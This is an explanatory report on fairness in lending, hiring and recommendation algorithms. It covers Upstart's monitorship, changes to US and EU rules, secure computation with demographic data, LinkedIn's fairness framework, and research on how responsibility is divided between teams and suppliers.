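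Lenders also have to decide how much fairness is enough. A common rule of thumb from employment law treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. By that measure, the lender could adopt the alternative and stop looking, but under a stricter limit of 0.90 it would have to continue.

The approval ratio also doesn't show how the errors changed. The alternative makes 26 errors in group B instead of 28, but 38 in group A instead of 32. In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) criticise the traditional focus on equal outcomes and argue that fair lending should also consider how accurately a model predicts creditworthiness for different groups. At this lender, the alternative lowers the error rate in group B only from 14% to 13%, so the better approval ratio does little for good borrowers in that group whom the model still misjudges.

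### The dispute at Upstart

Upstart, an online lending platform, had this kind of argument partly in public. Its AI model assesses applicants on behalf of banks and investors, and considers where they went to college. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, claimed that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more for loans than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

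Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and used graduates' average incomes instead. It then adjusted for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. For example, if graduates of those colleges earn $50,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $60,000, a college in the first group with an average of $55,000 is 10% above its group's average. Upstart would treat it like a college in the second group with an average of $66,000.

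The monitor tested the model's inputs and found no evidence that any was a close proxy for race. But the ratio of Black applicants' approval rate to white applicants' was below the monitor's threshold of 0.90. The public reports don't give the exact figure. According to National Mortgage News, Upstart called such disparities "an industry-wide challenge" caused by decades of racial inequality.

The monitor then searched for alternatives by removing combinations of inputs and changing the model's settings. It compared their performance using Upstart's own error score, which is lower when the model better predicts default and early repayment. Upstart calculated this score by dividing past loans into parts and testing the model on each part after training it on the others. The monitor used the variation between five such tests to estimate a margin of 10 points around the average score. The average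 from another set of tests would have a 68% chance of falling within that margin.

The monitor proposed that Upstart treat an alternative as good enough if its average score fell within the margin. The monitor focused on two candidates.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better, figure not published | At least 0.90 |
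| Increase in loans that applicants accept | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| Fall in expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% | 12.2% |

By this standard, Model 2 was acceptable but Model 4 wasn't. Upstart would probably have earned more at first from either model, because it gets a fee for each loan an applicant accepts. The banks and investors would have borne the direct losses and could have taken their money elsewhere. The profit figures are based on the assumption that the current model correctly predicts every borrower's behaviour, which the monitor considered false.

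Upstart argued that the monitor was making the wrong comparison. Upstart tests two models on the same data and measures the difference between them directly, which can reveal that one is consistently worse even if both models' scores vary a lot between tests. The monitor replied that a statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter in practice.

Both arguments have some force. At the invented lender, a margin calculated in a similar way from 1,000 applicants would be about 0.75 percentage points, so the alternative's accuracy of 93.6% would be close enough to 94%. With 100,000 applicants, the margin would be less than 0.1 points and the lender could reject the same model. It seems odd that a lender should have to adopt a fairer model only if it has tested the model on few applicants. The monitor faced a similar problem when it ran 15 tests instead of five. Its margin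 fell to about 5 points, and Model 2 only just qualified at 4.8, although the monitor thought this margin was probably too narrow.

The monitor's better evidence came from a separate experiment on loans made later. It trained a simplified version of the current model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019. This suggests that a model's advantage in development can largely disappear once conditions change. The result isn't conclusive, because the experiment covered only one later quarter and the monitor had used some information from that period to choose the alternative's inputs. Model 2 also predicted defaults about as well as the current model, so its disadvantage seems to have come mostly from predicting early repayment less accurately. Early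 repayment costs investors money but doesn't mean that the borrower is in trouble.

Upstart had updated its model by the time the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended its method for future versions instead of asking Upstart to adopt Model 2. Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations, including tests before every update and a search for alternatives whenever the approval ratio fell below 0.90. It rejected the standard for deciding which alternatives were good enough, saying its business depended on the most accurate predictions possible. It also developed its own adversarial method for reducing disparities, but planned to use it mainly when the ratio was below 0.80, because of the cost. The monitor didn't verify how well Upstart's method worked.

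In its final report, in March 2024, the monitor warned that companies may "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model if they insist that it perform as well as their current one. This is likely, because the current model is usually the one that scored best on the measure the company cares about, so almost any change made for another reason will lower that score. The monitor acknowledged that a court might still side with Upstart. The monitor had far more access than outside researchers normally get, but the decision to adopt a fairer model remained Upstart's.

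### The rules in late 2026

The federal government has since given lenders less reason to have this argument. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of rules that include disparate impact, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). Black and colleagues report that the CFPB had already announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence.

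The CFPB proposed new ECOA rules in November 2025 and published the final version on 22 April 2026. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rules as proposed. The agency removed the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, and declared that ECOA doesn't recognise it (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rules' effective date was 21 July 2026 (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026).

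The CFPB argues that ECOA's wording, unlike that of some other discrimination laws, doesn't provide for disparate impact, according to the law firm WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. Opponents can point to the old regulation, which the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) says had contained the effects test since 1977 and stated that Congress intended it. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently read ECOA to prohibit disparate impact. The CFPB can change its own rules and stop enforcing them, but it can't change the statute, so the question will probably end up in court.

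On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB in federal court over its fair lending rule. NCLC, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

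The new rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for a special purpose credit programme, which offers credit to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed such a programme during the monitorship, with lower rates for applicants from certain neighbourhoods, but the monitor and the advocacy groups didn't endorse it.

Mortgage lenders in the US can still face disparate impact claims, because the ECOA rule doesn't amend the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015. Some states also have their own rules. New Jersey adopted one on disparate impact, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association argues the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal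 law forbids. Lenders' lawyers gave much the same reason for keeping race data away from engineers.

There is little evidence yet of how the changes have affected fair lending programmes. Black and colleagues finished their interviews before the new rule, so their findings describe the system it replaced. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026), published the day the rule came out, predicts that lenders will worry less about statistical outcomes and more about how they make and document decisions. Outsiders may not learn the effects for some time, because regulators keep their examinations confidential.

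The interviews still give reasons to expect less testing. Participants said that examinations were the main reason lenders tested models and looked for alternatives, and a lender that did only what examiners expected can now do less. A large lender might keep its programme because of state rules, private lawsuits or the possibility that a later government will restore the old regulation. But one lawyer warned that testing that the law does not require can add to a company's legal risk, since a test that finds a disparity could help a plaintiff. Lenders that keep testing may therefore put more of the work under their lawyers' control, and their engineers would learn even less about what is wrong with a model.

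## A European recruitment platform and the missing demographic data

US lenders that have demographic data, or estimates of it, often keep it from the engineers who build their models. Many technology companies never collect people's race, so their data scientists can't check for racial disparities directly. Privacy and legal staff would have to approve collecting it, and they have reasons to refuse.

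Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations about this problem for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. Ten had technical jobs, nine led larger teams, seven were product, programme or project managers, and four worked in law or policy. About 80% of the interviewees worked in the United States. Almost all the interviewees described access to demographic data as a significant barrier to fairness work.

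Nearly every company that collected its own data had people's age and gender. Few participants could see data on race unless they worked in hiring, healthcare or, occasionally, finance. "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" said a product manager at a social media company. Teams therefore tested for the attributes they had data on. A manager in telecoms said gender came first "because we can do something about that". If the invented lender tested only for age and gender, it might find nothing wrong even though it approved group B at three-quarters of group A's rate.

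### Who refuses, and why

Most participants' legal and privacy teams took their lead from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, even though most participants worked in the US. One of its principles is to collect only the data an organisation needs. Fairness staff therefore had to prove that they needed people's race to look for a problem they hadn't yet found, and many requests for new data failed at this point. Companies were also wary of estimating race, as US lenders do, partly because people who ask for a copy of their data might have a right to see the estimate.

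Lawyers worried that a bias test could be used as evidence in a lawsuit, particularly if the company had no plan to reduce any disparity it found. The same worry exists in US lending.

Some fairness staff also had to show that the data would improve performance against one of the company's targets, and if they couldn't, the company might abandon the work. One manager said asking users about race was "kind of off the table", because people already distrusted the company with their data. But some companies that the public had criticised for biased services started collecting limited data in response.

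Teams that had the data could not always use it. One researcher told a policy team that a product worked badly for a particular group, and the team asked why anyone was testing for that when the company had no policy on it. Andrus and colleagues report that a substantial minority of participants had shelved work on a group because of such conflicts.

### Reasons not to collect it

Andrus and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that companies should simply collect the data. Some of the practitioners didn't trust their own employers to use it only for fairness. Users were suspicious too. When one social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves to make search results more diverse, the typical response was "then what are you not showing me?"

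The categories can also be wrong. A product manager in hiring had to use the official US categories, six for race and two for gender, which left out many people. More detailed categories create small groups, where it is hard to tell a disparity from chance.

The strongest objection is that a company may collect the data and do nothing with it. Andrus and colleagues compare this to a debate during the COVID-19 pandemic, when critics argued that publishing infection data by race, without a commitment to reduce health inequalities, could encourage people to blame the communities that suffered most. Andrus and colleagues recommend that an organisation set a clear goal for its fairness work and decide how to give the relevant teams the power to achieve it before it asks anyone for their race.

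This is good advice, though a company can't always know in advance what it will need to fix. At one healthcare organisation, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language information about sepsis. They would have missed this gap if somebody had deleted the language data to make the model fairer, and no change to the model would have filled it.

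### What lawyers, a platform and computer scientists wanted

An outside organisation could hold the demographic data. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes how computer scientists, lawyers and a European recruitment platform designed such a system together. The platform has over 10 million candidates and 60,000 active companies, and ranks applicants with an algorithm. Three of the paper's eight authors work at InfoJobs, a recruitment company in Spain, so this is the designers' own account of their project.

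The lawyers and the platform's staff first wrote separate lists of requirements. The lawyers started from the GDPR's ban on using "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. For monitoring a system already in use, they thought the only realistic exception was consent. But consent has to be freely given, and job applicants may be afraid to refuse a company that can reject them. The lawyers therefore wanted an independent third party to ask for the data, and only after applicants had heard whether they got the job. They also required that answering be voluntary and that the answers be used only to monitor fairness.

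The platform's staff didn't want direct access to sensitive data, partly because candidates might find it intrusive to be asked for it. They asked for charts that both recruiters and data scientists could understand, advice on how many applicants a reliable comparison needs, and thresholds for when a disparity should cause concern. They also wanted reports they could reuse to show regulators that they were complying with the law, and software that would run on ordinary corporate systems.

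The computer scientists proposed secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing each other the data. A common alternative, differential privacy, adds random noise to the results, which can make them unreliable when a job has few applicants. The proposed method avoids the noise, but its privacy guarantee holds only if both parties follow the procedure and don't secretly pool what they have.

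### Counting people without seeing their answers

Suppose three people apply for a job. For each applicant, the third party records 1 if they are in group B and 0 if they are in group A. It adds a random number to each answer and gives the result to the platform, keeping the negative of that random number for itself. These two numbers, called secret shares, add up to the original answer.

| Applicant | Answer | Random number | Platform's share | Third party's share |
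|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 38 | −37 |
| 2 | 0 | 82 | 82 | −82 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 16 | −15 |
| Total | 2 | | 136 | −134 |

The third party deletes the answers. Each side then adds up its own shares and reveals only the total. Since 136 − 134 = 2, two of the applicants belong to group B. The platform can't tell which two, provided the random numbers come from a large enough range.

Now suppose the platform shortlisted applicants 1 and 2. Their shares add up to 120 on the platform's side and −119 on the third party's. The total is 1, so one of them belongs to group B. The platform has therefore shortlisted one of the two applicants in group B (50%) and the only applicant in group A (100%). It can compare these rates to check for demographic parity.

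With so few applicants, the result can reveal which group someone belongs to. If only one of the two group B applicants made the shortlist, the other must be applicant 3, the only person who didn't. Secure computation hides the input data, but people can still deduce information from the result. He and colleagues recommend a minimum number of applicants because small samples are unreliable, and this minimum would also help protect privacy.

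The full design can handle more than two groups, as well as combined groups such as older women. When people decline to answer, it still creates shares for them, using a dummy value that the calculation ignores, so the platform can't tell who answered.

The platform keeps the applications, rankings, hiring outcomes and its own shares of the split answers. The third party briefly sees each answer before splitting it, so applicants have to trust it to delete the original. He and colleagues suggest that a research centre or a non-profit could act as the third party, but do not say who should qualify or who would supervise them.

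The platform and the third party jointly calculate figures for each group, such as its share of applicants, how much attention its members probably get from recruiters given their rankings, and how often they are shortlisted or hired. Recruiters, developers and compliance staff see only these figures, on a dashboard. If they find a possible case of discrimination, the company using the system reports the case to the company that built the system, which may be a different company.

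One of the measures compares only qualified applicants, so somebody has to decide who is qualified. The platform has too many applicants to assess by hand, and its staff expected to rely on an algorithm's matching scores. If those scores underrate group B, many of its good applicants won't count as qualified, and the comparison will leave them out.

### What the platform built and what it left out

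The platform's staff built a demonstration version and ran it on 1,778,532 real applications for 8,429 jobs from the first half of 2024. The whole process took about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines. In a separate test on synthetic data, the secure calculation differed from an ordinary one by about a billionth on average.

The work took a data scientist about five months, with help from other data staff and a product manager. Most of that time went into combining data from different company systems, calculating figures in advance so the dashboard would load quickly, and redesigning the charts.

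The demonstration shows that the calculation is practical on a large scale, but it avoided the dispute over sensitive data because it used only age and gender. Many candidates had already given these to the platform, and neither is a special category under the GDPR. The platform also acted as the third party, so it held both sets of shares and could have recombined them. Nobody asked applicants for their ethnicity, and we don't know how many would have answered.

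Which applicants answer matters as much as how many do. Suppose the invented lender asks applicants for their demographic group after telling them its decision, and 60% of approved applicants reply but only 30% of refused applicants do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who reply | 288 of 480 | 54 of 90 |
| Refused applicants who reply | 96 of 320 | 33 of 110 |
| Approval rate among those who reply | 75% | 62% |
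| True approval rate | 60% | 45% |

The approval ratio appears to be 0.83 but is really 0.75. The lender could correct this by giving more weight to replies from refused applicants, because it knows how many people it refused. But if refused applicants in group B were especially reluctant to reply, the lender couldn't tell how many of them were missing. He and colleagues suggest the system could report a range of possible values in such cases, though they warn the range may be too wide to be useful.

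The replies may also be too few to draw conclusions about a single job. Jobs in the platform's data have an average of 211 applications each. If a tenth of applicants replied and a tenth of those belonged to a particular minority, each job would have about two replies from that group.

Combining jobs or employers gives larger samples, but the average can hide gaps at some of them. For example, one employer with 900 applicants might treat two groups equally, while two employers with 50 applicants each have a gap of 20 percentage points. The average gap is 2 points if every applicant counts equally and 13 if every employer does. He et al. recommend showing both averages.

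The team found it harder to help people interpret the figures than to calculate them. In their example, women make up 39% of the applicants for a job. This is below the platform's average of 43% but above the 35% for similar jobs, so a salesperson and a compliance officer could reasonably describe it in opposite ways. The team also couldn't settle on legally appropriate thresholds for most uses, which made the dashboard less useful as an automatic alarm.

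The company's legal team reviewed the dashboard during development, and He and colleagues say the experience helped to formalise the early involvement of legal, product, design and other staff in AI projects. They don't report any change in how the platform ranked applicants.

### European rules since July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, treats hiring systems as high-risk and requires the companies that develop them to keep monitoring them after launch. The original Act let these companies use special categories of data to find and correct bias, but only bias in the data they used to train, validate and test a system. The lawyers on the recruitment project therefore relied on consent for monitoring after launch.

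The EU changed these rules after that analysis. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the old exception with Article 4a, which came into force on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new article extends the permission to deployers (organisations that use an AI system) and to systems that aren't high-risk. Its legal basis is a substantial public interest in detecting and correcting bias, so an organisation that qualifies shouldn't need each person's consent.

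An organisation can use the exception only if this is strictly necessary and it meets all of these conditions:

- It can't do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art privacy measures.
- It lets only authorised people see the data and documents their access.
- It doesn't send the data to other parties or let them have access.
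- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

National Law Review reports that EU data protection authorities asked for strict limits and safeguards in a January 2026 opinion on the proposal.

The new exception doesn't clearly solve the problem of monitoring hiring systems in use. For providers of high-risk systems, Article 4a still refers to the rules on training, validation and testing data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act defines testing data as data for checking a system before it goes on the market or into service. The wording for deployers is broader and covers possible biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, without being limited to particular datasets.

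A company that uses a hiring model may therefore have clearer permission to check it for ethnic bias than the provider that has to monitor it. A platform that builds and uses its own model could argue that being a deployer gives it the same permission, but a cautious lawyer may not want to be the first to test that argument.

The ban on sharing data complicates the recruitment project's design, in which the third party collects the answers and sends a share of each answer to the platform. If the platform relied on Article 4a instead of consent, its lawyers would have to work out whether an independent third party could take part. If it couldn't, the platform might have to collect the data itself, which its staff had wanted to avoid.

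Fairness staff also can't yet rely much on the law to persuade reluctant colleagues. Article 4a permits deployers to look for bias but doesn't oblige them to. The European Union postponed the main requirements for high-risk hiring systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

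### The people who translate the rules

Even with permission to collect the data, some companies would have trouble meeting the conditions. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people in the EU about data quality and the law, conducted between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or built models, and four did legal and compliance work at audit firms. The researchers found most participants through their own professional networks or industry events, and had no access to the companies' systems to check what participants said.

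Deleting someone's data was a particular problem because, even after a company removed a record from its main database, traces remained in old training data and in model inputs calculated from the record. Ethnicity data could spread in the same way if a team copied it into several systems, so keeping it separate from the start would be safer.

Recording why a team needed the data would also take extra work. Participants' software could show what had changed between two versions of a model, but not the legal reason for using a new source of data. A data scientist at a bank, who spent weeks each year writing a 200-page compliance report, described reconstructing such reasons as "detective work we shouldn't have to do".

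Legal and technical staff sometimes disagreed about whose job this was. One data analyst's team thought the lawyers were reviewing its procedures, but "Legal thought we were controlling it". The two groups could also mean different things by "accurate" data. Lawyers meant that a person's record was correct, whereas engineers looked for statistical patterns in data they had already processed. A dataset could pass the engineers' checks and still give the wrong ethnicity for a particular applicant.

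Some technical teams relied on informal "compliance champions", colleagues who turned legal guidance into engineering tasks. This bridging work took up a lot of their time. Wang and Groth also write that such people usually lack formal authority, a point they take from Madaio's 2020 checklist study rather than their own interviews. If this holds here too, a champion could explain to a privacy lawyer why a fairness test needs ethnicity data, but couldn't approve the request.

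Legal and technical staff both wanted to work together earlier, because late advice could force engineers to change a nearly finished system. But earlier advice wouldn't settle every conflict. The researchers asked participants about a hypothetical model that worked badly for some groups after launch. One participant, who built models at a bank, recognised the problem: "We want to fix it, but the business still wants the model live."

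## Dividing responsibility between model teams and product teams

A company can try to settle such disputes in advance by deciding which team answers for which kind of unfairness. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) sets out LinkedIn's division as "AI Fairness = Equal AI Treatment + Product Equity". Model teams must make predictions equally reliable for every group, and product teams address the remaining inequalities through features, policies and design.

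### Equal scores and unequal exposure

LinkedIn tests models that allocate scarce opportunities, such as places in a list of recommended people, for predictive parity. A model has predictive parity if people with the same score Ŷ have the same rate of outcome Y, whichever group A they belong to (Y ⊥ A | Ŷ). If the scores also match the actual outcome rates, the model is equally calibrated across groups, so people scored 0.3 respond 30% of the time in each group.

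Suppose a small networking site scores 1,000 members of each group on how likely they are to accept an invitation to connect. Each member gets a score of either 0.3 or 0.1.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.3 | 600 | 200 |
| Would accept, of those scored 0.3 | 180 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Scored 0.1 | 400 | 800 |
| Would accept, of those scored 0.1 | 40 (10%) | 80 (10%) |

The model passes, but if the site recommends only people scored 0.3, group A gets 75% of the recommendations and group B gets 25%, although the groups are the same size. This fails demographic parity. A bigger problem is that the site recommends 82% of the people in group A who would accept (180 of 220) and only 43% of those in group B (60 of 140). LinkedIn's stated principle is that "similarly qualified members should receive similar opportunities". The model meets that standard only if "similarly qualified"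 means having the same score.

The site could replace 100 people from group A with 100 from group B who scored 0.1. Group B's share would rise to 37.5%, but accepted invitations would fall from 240 to 220. The scores wouldn't change, so the model would still pass. Under LinkedIn's division, the swap is a product decision, and a product manager whose bonus depends on new connections has a reason to refuse it.

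There may be a remedy with fewer drawbacks, because a model's scores can be accurate on average for a group but wrong for some of its members. The 800 members of group B scored 0.1 might include 100 who would accept 30% of the time and 700 who would accept about 7% of the time, which still averages 10%. This can happen when a group has rarely used the site and the model has little data about it. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues suggest showing such members in a small share of sessions, such as 5%, and training the model on the results. If the networking site found those 100 people, it could recommend them in addition to everyone it recommends now. LinkedIn's figures for this strategy are also hypothetical.

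Other models, such as those behind LinkedIn's job search, don't allocate anything scarce. LinkedIn checks that job search results reach a minimum quality for every group.

### LinkedIn's case for the split

Fairness definitions conflict, and choosing between them takes knowledge that engineers often don't have. If a recruiter's search returns 80 men and 20 women, an engineer can check whether the scores are equally accurate for both. But judging whether 20 is too few requires knowing how many qualified women there are, what kept others from qualifying, and whether the job needs the qualifications the recruiter asked for. LinkedIn holds that engineers shouldn't have to make such decisions. It also worries that if engineers build a boost for one group into a model, the boost may stay in place after the reason for it has gone.

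Product teams have other options. LinkedIn has told recruiters when women are under-represented in their searches, and it lets them hide candidates' names and photos. It also counts some algorithms as product equity, such as one that reorders candidates so that each page of results reflects the proportions in the qualified pool. The boundary between model and product work therefore depends on the purpose of a change, and a model team may still have to write the code for a product change.

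This gives engineers a clear task, but it doesn't avoid the trade-off between definitions of fairness. LinkedIn chose once for all its model teams by making predictive parity the default. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues concede that this standard can preserve the status quo and even harm under-represented groups, and they call it a "conscious choice".

Their main example is People Also Viewed, a list of profiles that appears beside the one a member is looking at. The model was underrating women, who formed more connections than men with the same score, a gap of 13.3% on LinkedIn's measure. Adding other information about members, but not gender, reduced the gap to 10.7% at best. Adjusting the scores by gender removed the gap in tests on past data. In a live experiment the adjustment also reduced the gap, and clicks and other actions on recommended profiles rose by 2%.

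The team then checked whether appearing in more lists led to more harassment of women. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and reported slightly fewer as unwanted. They replied to 30.6% of messages, down from 31.3%. These comparisons are rough, since the same woman could have an adjusted score in some members' lists and the old score in others.

In this example, a model team found a bias, fixed it and looked at the consequences for users. The case was easy because the fairer model did better on the product's main measure, so it doesn't show what LinkedIn does when product equity would reduce clicks. Some companies also couldn't copy the fix, because it uses each person's gender to set their score, which a US lender, for example, generally can't do.

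### What LinkedIn tests and what outsiders see

LinkedIn has since extended its tests to race. About 6% of its US members have told the company their race or ethnicity, so it mostly estimates these from surnames and locations, as many lenders do. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how two teams run the tests together. The responsible AI team holds the estimates, and the product team whose model is being tested holds the scores and outcomes. Encryption lets them combine the data without either team seeing the other's records. Unlike model builders at some US lenders, the product team can read the final result.

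The researchers tested two ranking systems and found no statistically significant disparity in either, but neither result is conclusive. One test combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single group, which could hide a problem affecting only one of the three. In the other, ranking quality for every group was below 80% of the overall figure, which would be impossible if the groups made up the whole test population. The researchers think the sample differed from that population because they had to restrict it to some US members.

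Both tests cover the model's half of the division. They measure whether the ranking follows relevance and whether each group gets results of similar quality, but not whether groups get equal exposure. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* measured exposure, using gender and race inferred for the people in LinkedIn's search results, and found under-representation. A system such as the model that gave group B 25% of the places can pass LinkedIn's kind of test but fail a test of exposure.

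Users also notice how many people see their posts, but not whether a model's predictions are calibrated. In late 2025, many women on LinkedIn reported that more people saw their posts after they hid their gender or presented themselves as men, according to The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*. The Independent reported that Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI and a co-author of the 2023 framework, replied that the feed doesn't use gender and that unequal reach "doesn't automatically imply unfair treatment or bias".

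Jain's point about reach is correct, and it follows from the framework. The point about gender is weaker evidence than it sounds. The original People Also Viewed model didn't use gender either, and it still underrated women. LinkedIn's better evidence is that its teams tested a number of these posts and found that gender and pronouns hadn't influenced how it distributed them, a statement quoted in Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?*

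### Harm in somebody else's module

LinkedIn's critics could argue that the division itself is the problem. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports on interviews with 27 people who build AI, all but one of them men. They worked in universities, on open-source projects, and in companies ranging from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 employees. Participants generally accepted that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought somebody else should deal with it.

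Widder and Nafus trace this division of responsibility partly to modularity. Since the 1970s, programmers have split large programs into modules that people can use without knowing how they work inside. This saves a great deal of effort, but Widder and Nafus argue that it also leads engineers to treat whatever lies outside their module, including the people the software affects, as outside their job.

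One engineer interviewed, who built demonstrations of machine translation from existing components, did not take full responsibility for those components, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought that "final responsibility lies at the client's side". People closer to the client may not take it on either. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with users, and was trying to get out of customer meetings altogether.

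Teams did do some ethics work, especially on privacy and on bias that engineers could measure within their own module. A researcher working on military AI worried about mathematical bias in the weapons but was less concerned about bias in the customers' choice of targets. Teams often gave contractors less prestigious tasks, such as writing model cards, short documents that describe a model's uses and limits.

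LinkedIn's framework addresses part of this criticism. It makes model teams responsible for biased scores, so they can't dismiss the bias as the client's problem. LinkedIn also expects product teams to support corrections to models and monitor the results. This resembles one of Widder and Nafus's proposals, to strengthen the connections between modules.

The product teams' half of the division is less convincing. LinkedIn gave model teams a formula and steps to follow, but Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues left the details of product equity for later work. At the small networking site, the model team could prove that it had done its job while group B got 25% of the places, but nobody could show that the product team hadn't done its own, because that job was never defined. The site could fix this fairly easily by requiring the product team to explain in writing any share below, say, 40%, much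 as some lenders investigate a low approval ratio.

Like LinkedIn, Widder and Nafus think engineers cannot see and control everything that happens to their software, and they criticise ethics checklists for assuming otherwise. LinkedIn responds by giving engineers a narrower task, whereas Widder and Nafus's most radical proposal is to give up modularity and build software directly with the people it will affect. In their example, a team making a patient intake form met community health workers every week for 19 months, then every two weeks for another six months. That could work for a clinic, but it is hard to imagine for a feature used by hundreds of millions of people, where better connections between teams seem more realistic.

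### Who sees the problem, who can fix it and who pays

Even good connections between teams don't help if neither team is responsible for a problem. For *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who worked on generative AI at one large technology company. The paper doesn't name the company, but all the researchers worked there and five of the six list Google as their affiliation. The researchers usually interviewed one person per team, so most accounts give only one person's perspective.

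One team wanted to launch a tool that let blind and low-vision people ask questions about an image. The tool included a safety classifier, a model that blocks content such as pornography. A safety analyst noticed that a blind user couldn't get a description of an image that a sighted user could look at. The analyst thought the company should go against its responsible AI policy in this case.

The classifier might treat every user identically and make no mistakes by its own standard, so an equal-treatment test would miss the problem. It appears only when somebody compares what blind users can access with what sighted users can already see. That makes it a matter of product equity, but the product team couldn't switch off the blocks because exceptions to the policy needed approval from senior leaders. Those leaders might reasonably worry that a model allowed to describe explicit images would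 also produce explicit text elsewhere. Refusing an exception would spare the company that risk but leave blind users with less access than everyone else. Moharana and colleagues don't report what happened.

In another case, a data scientist's team built a content-creation application on another team's generative model, and the company supplied the application to outside clients. The data scientist asked who would be responsible if, for example, the model generated more people of colour than others. Clients would probably see such a pattern first. The application team could change its instructions to the model or filter the results, but only the model team could retrain the model. No one had decided which team was responsible for such problems, so no team had a budget for them.

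People sometimes find the cause of a fairness problem but don't fix it. A research engineer found that an early model showed too many people with cerebral palsy or in wheelchairs when it depicted disability, and traced this to specific training data. Changing the data was complicated, and the engineer never tried. The same engineer suspected that the company's language models often portrayed disabled people as inspirational because the company had designed them to be positive. A cheerful tone may suit most products, but the team that chose it might not test how it affects stories about disability.

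Evidence of a fairness problem can also disappear before it reaches the product team. Another data scientist couldn't analyse some speech recordings because they were unintelligible, and a coworker said they probably came from people with speech disabilities. The data scientist had no way to confirm this and no plan for handling such data, so they left the recordings out. A product team that received the analysis might never learn that it excluded the people a voice product was most likely to fail.

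The company had two review processes that could have caught such problems. Its accessibility guidelines were detailed but written mainly for ordinary screens and apps. Its responsible AI guidelines covered stereotypes and unsafe content, but reviewers concentrated on characteristics such as race and gender. "We never focused on disability," said one safety analyst. Each group of reviewers could assume the other was responsible for problems that involved both AI and disability.

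Money made these disputes harder. When a hardware team asked a software team who would fix an accessibility problem, the software team's user-experience manager called it a "hot potato". The same manager spent six months unofficially doing the accessibility work for a new AI product. She added accessibility to its requirements and borrowed testers from another team, and eventually a programme manager found some funding. A research manager said every project came back to the question of who would pay for the user studies, data and staff, and thought teams should budget for disabled users from the start. Teams might still disagree about who should pay, but they would do so while they still had money to spend.

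### When another company supplies the model

A senior manager can order two teams in the same company to share information or split costs, but between companies much of this depends on a contract. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can't see who else is involved in a system or what they are doing. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those firms deal with, but little beyond that.

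A model's provider often doesn't know how its customers use it, and customers rarely know how the provider trained and tested it. Assessing the risk of unfairness takes both kinds of knowledge, so in many cases nobody can do it reliably. Cobbe and colleagues draw this conclusion from how cloud services and their contracts work, not from interviews or measurements, so they can't say how often this lack of knowledge leads to unfair products.

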